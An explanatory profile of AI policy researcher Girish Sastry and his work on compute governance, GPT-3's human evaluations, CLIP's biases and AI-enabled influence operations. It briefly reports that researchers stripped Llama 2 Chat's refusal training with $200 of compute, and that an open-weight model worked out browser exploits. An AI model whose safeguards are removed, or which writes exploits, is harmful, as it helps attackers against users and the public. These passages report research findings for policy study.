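# Girish Sastry on governing AI through computing power

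## Who is Girish Sastry, and what has he worked on besides compute?

Girish Sastry is an independent researcher in AI policy who previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with Lennart Heim and seventeen others. The paper argues that governments can watch and control the chips used for advanced AI more easily than its other inputs. His other joint papers cover machines that learn under human supervision, the effects OpenAI's models might have on people, and propaganda written by language models.

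Sastry was on OpenAI's policy research team. Husan Chahal, a researcher in the same group, said in an undated talk that the team studied OpenAI's impact on the world and advised both the company and outsiders on policies for dealing with advanced AI. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Sastry's work at OpenAI covered AI forecasting, security policy and compute governance. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. Compute governance means using control over compute, or information about it, to reach policy goals. The February 2024 report gives OpenAI as his employer, but by January 2025 he appears as independent in Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks that governments requested after a 2023 summit.

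In an earlier, purely technical paper, *Trial without Error* (2017), William Saunders, Sastry, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans wrote about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying things and collecting rewards. Some errors are too costly to make even once, so in the approach they studied, a person watches the program and overrides any action that could end in disaster. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper on the same family of methods, credits the 2017 work with training agents "without a single catastrophe".

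### What goes into a training run

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, is a language model. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them. Given some text, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During training, a computer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do that without repeating the training.

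An appendix to Brown and colleagues' *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, shows how to count the arithmetic. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights costs about twice as much again, so the total comes to six. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion weights and saw 300 billion tokens:

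6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 operations

The sum leaves out attention, a part of the calculation that usually accounts for less than a tenth of the total. By the same method, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 125 million weights, took 2.25 × 10^20 operations, about 1/1,400 as many as the full-size model. A training run of 10^26 operations would be roughly 320 times the size of GPT-3's.

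Inference doesn't adjust the weights, so it needs only the two operations per weight per token. GPT-3 can therefore write a 200-word article with about 10^14 operations, not counting those needed to read its instructions. Its training run used as many operations as writing about three billion such articles. Both the scale of training and the low cost of use matter in Sastry's work. Compute governance starts from the large number of chips that big training runs need, and a finished model is attractive to propagandists because it produces text cheaply.

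### Could readers spot GPT-3's news articles?

According to the list of contributions at the end of Brown and colleagues' paper, Sastry and Amanda Askell conducted the human evaluations of the model. Sastry also helped build the test tasks and the software that ran them, and he is one of ten people credited with writing the paper.

The main human evaluation tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. The researchers took 25 articles from newser.com, averaging 215 words, and gave each headline and subtitle to language models of eight sizes. Each prompt began with three earlier news articles as examples. A program picked the output closest in length to the original, so the researchers couldn't choose the best ones by hand. Around 80 participants in the United States judged each model's work. Every participant saw 25 articles, about half human-written, and rated each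 on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. The quiz had two versions with the human and machine articles swapped, so that no headline always appeared with the real article.

To check that readers were paying attention, another group judged articles from a deliberately bad model. They were right 86% of the time, excluding "I don't know" answers. Accuracy fell to 52% for articles from the full GPT-3 (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%), close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy tended to fall as the models grew, even though readers spent longer on the larger models' articles. The decline wasn't smooth, with accuracy at 61% for the second-smallest model and 68% for the third-smallest. Accuracy was also 52% for twelve longer articles of around 500 words, based on Reuters stories.

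This is good evidence that a short article from GPT-3 could pass as human writing, and probably an understatement of how easily. The participants knew that machines had written some of the articles and were looking for them, unlike someone scrolling through a news feed. However, they weren't allowed to look anything up. GPT-3 was given only a headline and invented the rest, so checking the facts could have helped readers spot its articles. The test also didn't measure whether anybody believed the articles or changed their mind after reading them, which matters more for propaganda.

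### Labels, faces and cameras

Sastry also co-wrote *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021), the paper on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. Given any list of labels, CLIP picks the one that best fits an image, with no further training. The paper's long section on social effects is joint work and should not be credited to Sastry alone.

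One experiment in it tested for demeaning errors. The researchers had CLIP sort 10,000 photographs of faces by race and gender, and added labels including "gorilla", "thief" and "criminal" to the options. CLIP put 4.9% of the faces into one of the animal categories. The rate was about 14% for photographs of Black people and under 8% for every other group. CLIP put 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women into the crime-related categories. Young people often received animal or crime labels, so the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again. Among children aged three to nine, the share with an animal or crime label dropped from 35.0% to 4.3%.

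That drop is the most useful result of the exercise. The model was the same in both runs, so much of the harm came from the list of labels, which CLIP's users choose themselves. A developer can therefore test a model like this before release and still miss the error that a customer will produce with a different list. The extra label was also only a partial fix, since it lowered the rate for people in their twenties only from 16.3% to 15.0%.

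The surveillance test used 515 images from security-camera footage. CLIP chose the right general description from at least six options 91.8% of the time. When the researchers added a nearly correct description, such as a car park with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%. On small details, such as whether a person stood in the corner, CLIP did little better than chance. It also correctly named the celebrity in 59.2% of photographs when choosing from 100 names, and in 43.3% when choosing from 1,000.

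Radford and colleagues acknowledge that purpose-built systems recognised faces better than CLIP, so an agency that wanted ordinary face recognition had little reason to use it. They worried more about unusual tasks for which nobody had collected training data, since CLIP needed no task-specific data. The celebrity result partly supports this concern, because CLIP had learned the names from pictures and captions on the public internet without being trained to recognise faces.

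### Propaganda by machine

Sastry worked with researchers at Georgetown University and Stanford on a question the GPT-3 quiz left open, which was what someone with bad intentions would do with text that passes for human. In October 2021 they held a two-day workshop for 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) grew out of that workshop and a good deal of further research. It defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. The message may be true or false, and the people behind it may be foreign or domestic.

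Goldstein and colleagues group their forecasts into actors, behaviour and content, a scheme already familiar to disinformation researchers. Cheaper text would bring in more propagandists and give an advantage to firms that run campaigns for hire. Campaigns would grow, and new tactics might appear, such as chatbots that argue with their targets one at a time. The writing would improve, especially for operators who know little of their target's language or culture. It would also be harder to detect, because investigators often catch a campaign when its accounts repeat the same text, and a language model can word every post differently.

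As further evidence, Goldstein and colleagues cite a field experiment by Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner, who sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators. GPT-3 wrote half of the emails and students wrote the rest. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, with no detectable difference on others. Goldstein and colleagues also describe a researcher who trained a freely available model on posts from the message board 4chan and then posted over 30,000 of its outputs there.

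The economic argument rests on a rough calculation. Suppose a propagandist earns a wage *w* per hour and can write *H* posts in that time. Each post then costs *w*/*H*. With a language model the propagandist only has to review posts, at a rate of *R* per hour, and keeps the usable share *p*. Each usable post now takes 1/*p* attempts, and each attempt costs the review time, *w*/*R*, plus the price of generating the text. If that price is negligible, as it is for a free model or one that serves many campaigns, the machine is cheaper whenever

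*R*/*H* > 1/*p*

If one output in five is usable, the model saves money once a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Someone who writes ten posts an hour and reads a hundred would halve the cost per usable post.

The condition is easy to meet, and models have become far more reliable since, which raises *p* and makes it easier still. But the formula covers only the writing. A campaign also needs accounts that look real, a way to reach its audience, and enough care to avoid being caught. If those take up most of the budget, generating text for free saves little. Goldstein and colleagues are cautious about the effects of such campaigns. They note that clicks and shares are poor measures of influence, and that intelligence agencies have exaggerated the success of their own operations.

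For countermeasures, they divide an operation into four stages and ask what could interrupt each:

- Building the model. Developers could make its output easier to detect, but propagandists would then turn to models without that feature.
- Getting access to it. Companies could screen their users more strictly, at the risk of losing customers to rivals that don't.
- Distributing the text. Social media platforms could demand proof that an account belongs to a person, though determined operators can often get round such tests.
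- Forming beliefs. Schools and other institutions could teach people to read critically, which may also make them distrust reliable sources.

Under the first stage they also list government controls on access to AI hardware, a year before the report on compute. They call export controls a "blunt instrument" for this purpose. They also observe that governments, often the most effective propagandists, are the best placed to evade such controls, which makes propaganda alone a weak argument for controlling chips.

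The forecasts can now be compared with the second *International AI Safety Report*, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat the use of AI in real influence operations as confirmed. They quote one security report that says this use "has picked up aggressively" and another that describes AI as a low-cost way to produce fake content on a larger scale. They judge that AI has likely contributed to the current level of activity, because several sources describe multiple groups using it to expand their operations. Sastry belonged to the writing group, so this is not a fully independent assessment of his earlier work, but the threat reports it quotes come from other organisations.

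The forecast about adoption was right. The forecast about scale has weaker support, since Bengio and colleagues report that phishing has increased, but say only that influence operations continue at a high level. It is almost impossible to tell from public cases whether machine-written campaigns are harder to discover, because those cases include only campaigns that somebody discovered.

There is now much more evidence on persuasion than the GPT-3 quiz. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, and some studies also find that the influence lasts. It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary life, because ethical concerns make it hard to test manipulation under realistic conditions. Researchers also do not yet know whether AI is as good at convincing people of false claims as of true ones.

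The evidence on countermeasures is less encouraging. Labeling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and there is little evidence that teaching people more about AI helps. People who know a lot about AI, or use it often, are just as likely to be deceived. This is a serious problem for the fourth stage in particular, where Goldstein and colleagues had hoped critical readers would help.

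### Later papers, and whose views they express

Since leaving OpenAI, Sastry has served in the writing groups of both International AI Safety Reports and co-authored two proposals about AI companies. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues' *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on which he is third of nine authors, is about companies that use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, or without ever doing so. It recommends rules on who inside a company may use such systems, a board to oversee them, and sharing safety information with governments. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent auditors with access to confidential material, including how a company allocates its compute. It sets out four levels of assurance, of which the lowest corresponds to the best current practice and the top two are not yet feasible.

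It is hard to say how much of this is Sastry's own opinion. The auditing paper has nearly fifty authors, and a footnote says that those other than Miles Brundage do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Both international reports carry a similar disclaimer. Goldstein and colleagues set out countermeasures without recommending any of them, and Sastry and his co-authors on the 2024 compute report disagreed about which policies were desirable. His position as first author of that report suggests that he had a leading part in it, and his return to the same subjects over several years shows what he thinks worth studying, but neither shows which policies he supports.

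He has said little in public under his name alone. The clearest statement is an undated proposal from the Effective Altruism Forum account Girish_Sastry for a centre to forecast and evaluate AI progress. According to the proposal, this work is spread across groups that do not all have the technical expertise, forecasting skill and institutional standing it requires. The centre would train forecasters, point out flaws in academic evaluations, and publish plain answers about how capable a given system is.

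## Why would compute be easier to govern than data, algorithms or people?

The 2024 report starts from the fact that data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can easily copy and share, while chips are physical objects. Few companies can make the advanced ones, they use a lot of electricity, and two people can't use the same chip at the same time. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governing compute can play an important part in governing AI, although they don't think it is enough by itself.

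A month later, three of the authors, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, put the case to policymakers in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024). Other researchers question how long the argument will hold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites the report on how easy large data centres are to detect, then describes training methods that may change this. Several of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, and in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call it "healthy" to suspect a bias towards AI developers.

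### More compute, better models

The argument for governing compute depends on compute being important to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. If a small computer could produce the best models, there would be little point in watching the large ones. According to the report, the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. The computing that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which explains a factor of 40 to 90. Most of the rest came from developers spending more on more chips.

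They did so because the results were predictable. Researchers measure how badly a language model predicts text by a number called its loss. As the training compute *C* grows, the loss *L* falls roughly according to a scaling law:

*L* ≈ *a* / *C*^*b*

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the design of the model. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion, so a developer can estimate the loss a large run will reach before paying for it. But loss doesn't directly measure usefulness, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a model's ability at a particular task can improve suddenly, in ways the scaling law doesn't predict.

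Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, around 1,600 times as many as GPT-3's.

But loss has become a worse guide to what a model can do. After a model learns to predict text, developers now train it further with reinforcement learning, for example on science problems and computer code. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss from the first stage does not reflect this later training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's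 own index of ability. This weakens the scaling law more than the report's premise, since reinforcement learning also uses compute.

### Four properties of chips

Large training runs are hard to hide, a property the report calls detectability. In 2024 a frontier run needed tens of thousands of chips linked by very fast connections. Amazon had recently announced a machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. A box of eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole machine would need more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Its owner must also find a large building, get permits and arrange a power supply. In 2023 only about 140 data centres in the world were above 100 megawatts.

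Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, and most large ones mainly do ordinary computing. A government could also hide one underground, at extra cost. But the sites have grown, and outsiders can estimate their size. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of that capacity.

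Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm. Taking a paper off a website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

The report calls compute "quantifiable" because an inspector can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. The inspector can use these figures to work out how large a model a data centre could train in a given time. Talent is much harder to measure. Counting citations favours older researchers and some fields over others, and rights to privacy and free association limit how closely a government should track engineers.

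Compute is also easier to govern because a few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. When the report came out, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips. It relied on machines that print very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML makes. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor could not appear quickly. Controls on AI chips could also leave most other electronics unaffected, since AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

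Chip design now looks less like a monopoly. Google and Amazon have their own AI chips, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's chips in a single quarter. But there are still few designers, and all of them need a factory that can make advanced chips. The chips are also concentrated geographically, with 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China.

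Sastry and colleagues rate compute, the other inputs and the finished model on each property:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

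These ratings are judgements, and some could change quickly. For example, a trained model's "medium" rating for excludability makes sense only while its developer keeps the weights private.

### What does a large training run cost?

A footnote in the report gives enough information to work out the price of 10^26 operations. An H100 can do at most 990 trillion operations per second. In practice chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so the footnote assumes that a training run gets 30% of this, or 297 trillion. That comes to about 1.07 × 10^18 operations per hour, so the whole run takes

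10^26 ÷ (1.07 × 10^18) ≈ 94 million chip-hours

At $5.60 per chip per hour, the cost is about $520 million. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 39,000 chips and 50 megawatts of power.

The report puts the cost of 10^26 operations at "no less than $100 million", which is true but much too low. The footnote bases that figure on GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, only a fifth as many. The correct figure strengthens Sastry and colleagues' argument that rules at this scale would affect only large companies.

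But this argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices have fallen at the same rate, the run would cost about a third as much by the end of 2026. On the footnote's assumptions, Colossus 2 could complete it in under three days, and a data centre with a hundredth of that capacity could complete it in about nine months.

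### Why not just regulate how people use AI?

Most safety rules apply to products when companies sell them or people use them. The report predicts that governments will regulate AI this way too, but argues that doing so would not prevent the most serious harms.

Models are hard to govern partly because it is hard to find every copy. Training takes thousands of chips, but a few dozen may be enough to run one copy. Developers sometimes publish a model's weights, and hackers or dishonest employees could steal weights that are kept private. The thieves might be criminals or hostile governments, who are unlikely to follow rules about safe use.

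A model can also cause serious harm even if few people use it. Someone might need to use it only once to design a dangerous pathogen, and could then share the design online. A model that is good at hacking might write a computer virus that spreads by itself. A model could even cause damage before its release, since one used inside an AI company may have access to private code and its own weights.

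For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues want governments to regulate development too, and they see compute as the easiest input to follow. They compare this approach to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts some of the ingredients of chemical weapons. This is a strong argument for acting before a model's release, but a weaker one for relying on chips. Compute records can help a regulator decide which companies to look at, but somebody still has to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous.

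### Are chips like uranium?

An appendix compares AI chips with uranium. Both are difficult to produce, have peaceful and harmful uses, and require a long, expensive process to yield anything dangerous: enrichment for uranium and training for AI. Nuclear inspectors carefully track where uranium comes from, where it goes and how its owners use it. Governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre in a similar way. In some respects this would be easier, because some steps in making AI chips depend on one company. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, oversees.

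The report describes weaknesses in the nuclear comparison. A chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, than like uranium itself. Chips also aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border. The nuclear rules took decades and several international crises to develop, a discouraging precedent for a technology that changes every few months.

Model weights are a more serious problem because anyone who downloads them has the finished product, whereas someone who knows how to design a nuclear weapon still needs the material to build one. Sastry and colleagues therefore urge governments to act before the weights of dangerous models become widely available. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes China's AI industry as heavily open-weight, meaning that developers there often publish their weights, so for many models it is already too late to do this.

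### Does the frontier stay expensive?

Compute is easiest to govern when an AI ability takes many operations, each operation is expensive, and the work has to happen in a large data centre. According to the report, progress is slowly weakening all three conditions.

Better algorithms and cheaper computation multiply each other's effects. Suppose that each year, better algorithms halve the operations needed for some ability and a dollar buys 1.49 times as many operations. The cost of that ability then falls by about two thirds a year, and a $100 million model costs less than $4 million after three years. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* now lists over 30 at that scale. By December 2025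 the largest data centre could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

Sastry and colleagues reply that regulators should focus on the most capable models at any given time rather than on a fixed level of ability. The richest developers also benefit from better algorithms, and can use them to train more capable models instead of saving money. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, the best ones should come from a few companies with very large data centres, which governments can monitor.

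Davidson (2026) offers some support for this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where he explains that many new algorithms help more as training runs grow. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Developers with the most chips would gain the most from such discoveries, even if everyone knew about them.

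The most important evidence on the other side came in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). These models, some of which advanced the frontier, each used less than a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, an older model. McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, though compute was still an important foundation.

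This doesn't refute the report, because Anthropic's strongest models could be exceptions to "most" and have used far more. The final training run also uses only part of the compute needed to make a model, since researchers, according to the report, need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A company might therefore need enormous data centres to discover a method but far fewer chips to apply it. A few rich companies would then still lead at the frontier, but their advantage would lie partly in knowledge. Algorithms score "low" for excludability in the report's table, and a rival who learned the method could skip most of the experiments.

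### Training without one big data centre

Developers can also split a training run across several sites, though this is difficult because the chips must constantly share their changes to the model's weights. Some large companies do it anyway, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites. Such a run would not be much harder to detect, since each site would still be one of the largest data centres in the world.

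Thousands of people sharing their computers over the internet would be much harder to monitor, but the simplest method of training a large model this way would be very slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a home connection uploading 60 megabits per second would take about eight days to share one set of changes to a model with 671 billion weights. Training such a model requires around 235,000 of these rounds, which would take about 5,000 years.

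Researchers have found ways to send much less data. In a method called DiLoCo, each computer trains alone for up to 500 steps before it shares its changes, with only a small loss in performance. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 32 cuts the traffic by another factor of eight. But efficiency falls as the network grows. By a rough extrapolation, a network of 10,000 computers would need six times as many operations as a single data centre to reach the same result.

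At the end of 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used up to 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what the largest frontier runs had used. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4 but not Grok 4.

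Anthropic's disclosure makes this forecast less reassuring. A training run of 10^26 operations is only about 170 times larger than the biggest one done over the internet in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the networks used for such runs could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Volunteers would still need algorithms as good as Anthropic's, plus extra compute to make up for their slow connections.

### Small models and cheap changes

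Some models are powerful without being large. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a third as many as GPT-3. A similar model could be dangerous if it helped people design pathogens. A compute limit low enough to stop such a model would also catch many harmless ones, so the report recommends other policies for this risk.

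People can also change a model cheaply after it has been trained. Meta tested its Llama 2 Chat model for safety and trained it to refuse harmful requests, then published the weights. Researchers removed most of this protection with one graphics processor and $200, and the altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. No control on large data centres would have prevented this.

Sastry and colleagues accept that a growing number of risky abilities will escape compute governance in these ways. They see compute governance as a way to influence when an ability spreads and who gets it first. Society could use any delay, and the large data centres it can still govern, to prepare defences. The delay may be short. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to work out how to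 attack six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

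## How could compute help governments see and steer AI development?

A government that can find and count AI chips could learn who is building advanced AI, which Sastry and colleagues call visibility, or influence who gets the chips, which they call allocation. They sketch four proposals for each and describe them as exploratory. Some resemble existing laws, while others depend on technology that nobody has built.

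### Counting chips from the outside

The simplest way for governments to gain visibility into AI development is to look for large data centres in satellite images and company announcements. They can then estimate which companies and countries have enough chips to train a frontier model, and use trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to forecast who could do so in a few years. This requires no new law, and nobody has to hand over private information.

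However, satellite images don't show who is renting a data centre's capacity. This leaves a large gap, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, and they rent most of that capacity to customers.

### Reporting to the government

Governments could require AI developers to report large training runs and cloud companies to report large customers. Reporting by cloud companies depends on a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that requires them to identify anyone who rents a large amount of compute. After an accident, a regulator could use these records to find out who was running a harmful model and ask the cloud company to shut it down.

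President Biden put both ideas into Executive Order 14110 in October 2023:

| Who had to report | What triggered the duty | What the government would learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | A model trained with over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences | Training plans, security measures and results of safety tests |
| Owners of computing clusters | Over 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power |
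| Cloud companies | A foreign customer renting enough compute for a training run above the threshold | Who the customer was, and the size of the job |

When the report came out, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, and one seemed to have crossed the biological threshold.

The rule for clusters did not cover every cluster that could train a reportable model. Reaching its threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100 chips, each performing 990 trillion operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at 30% of its maximum speed, would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 39 days. A developer willing to wait 100 days for the same run would need only 39,000 chips, too few to trigger the rule. The developer would still have had to report the model, but the government would have had no separate record of the cluster to check the report against.

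Reported information could also leak. Rivals who learn how much compute went into a model can work out how much they would have to spend to match it. A regulator that collected these figures from every leading company would be an attractive target for spies, and an official who left to work for a competitor could take secrets along. Sastry and colleagues warn that reporting could thus undermine its own purpose by helping others build the models that worry the government.

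KYC rules raise concerns about privacy and cost too. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules would barely affect ordinary consumers if they covered only direct buyers of large amounts of cloud compute. Cloud companies could also rely on what they already know, such as which type of chips a customer rents and for how long. But as AI companies use more compute, a threshold that affects few of them today could cover much of the industry.

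President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

### Which thresholds are law in late 2026?

According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues counted three or four models above the European threshold. Epoch AI's list now has more than 30.

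Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It makes developers of frontier models publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the law's threshold of 10^26 operations counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

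New York counts operations in the same way. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Developers with revenues above $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, normally every three months, send a state office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the public can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests, which reduces the danger of leaks.

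New York uses compute to decide who must report, but its required disclosures don't include how much compute a model used or where the chips are. The office can ask large developers for more information. Unless it does, the government will learn less about compute from this law than it would have from Executive Order 14110. AI companies usually keep their training figures secret, so the state will also depend on each developer to disclose that it has crossed the threshold.

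The state laws may not last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years.

### Is 10^26 the right number?

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point for regulation. It now thinks that threshold is too high, and since June has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than 10^26 operations, and said that a rule based only on this number could miss capable models. According to IT之家, he added that the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

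Counting reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem, because McCandlish's figure already includes it, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside both states' definitions of a frontier model, even though some of them advanced the frontier.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and they expect direct tests of ability to allow better rules. But a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, while those tests have to wait until the model exists. A compute threshold is a first filter, which picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Under Executive Order 14110, developers whose models crossed the threshold had to notify the government and share their test results, but the models were still legal.

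This is a good reason to have a threshold, but it also suggests setting a low one. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra paperwork and testing, but if it misses a dangerous one, there may be no second check. At the prices in the report's footnote, a run of 10^25 operations would have cost about $52 million in 2024. It might cost $17 million now, still far more than most universities and start-ups can spend.

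Even a lower threshold would miss some risks. California's legislature acknowledged in the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. backslashN worries more about international agreements. One proposed agreement would let researchers publish new algorithms, on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to exploit those algorithms too.

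### Who benefits from the rules?

Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than small ones. They may also gain influence over the officials who regulate them, a problem known as regulatory capture. The report discusses requiring a licence to use large amounts of compute, which is stricter than requiring companies to report their use. It cites critics concerned about barriers to competition, capture and centralised power, including Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, who both wrote in 2023.

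These concerns also apply to the report's authorship. Five of the nineteen authors, including Sastry, gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and OpenAI could benefit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Thierer and Howard wrote before the report came out, so they were objecting to the policies and not to the report's authors.

Heim and colleagues called suspicion of bias healthy, but the report's content gives that suspicion only limited support. The report doesn't recommend licences, and some of its proposals would hurt OpenAI, such as letting a government hold back the company's chips. Anthropic's request for a lower threshold is also hard to explain by self-interest alone. The company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so the change would bring more of its own models under the rules, although it would also bring in some smaller rivals.

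### Tracking every chip

Under the third visibility proposal, companies that make, sell or resell AI chips would report every transfer to an international registry. If the registry showed that a company had bought 100,000 chips but inspectors found only 80,000, the company would have to explain what happened to the other 20,000.

For a chip registry to work, each chip needs an identity that nobody can copy. One idea is to use a physical feature of the chip as a fingerprint, but engineers still have to find a cheap way to do this without damaging the chip. A factory could also leave some chips, called "ghost chips", out of the registry. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could monitor those factories' machines and look for undeclared purchases of materials.

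A corrupt or oppressive government might misuse a registry of everyone who owns a lot of computing power. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting the registry to certain chips, or to large quantities of them, so that it reveals little about individuals. They compare it with existing financial rules, such as the US requirement that businesses report cash payments above $10,000.

### Checking what the chips are doing

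A registry shows where chips are but not what their owners use them for. Inspectors could find out by examining the work, but that might expose medical records, trade secrets or military projects. A chip also processes only a stream of very basic instructions, which are hard to interpret.

Cloud companies can already learn something about a customer's work without looking at its data, because they know how many chip-hours the customer has paid for. A customer who has used a million hours on H100s can have performed only about 10^24 operations at the report's assumed speed, far too few to train a model that requires 10^26. Internet traffic can also suggest whether a cluster is training a model or serving a finished one, since a cluster that serves a model constantly exchanges data with users, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site.

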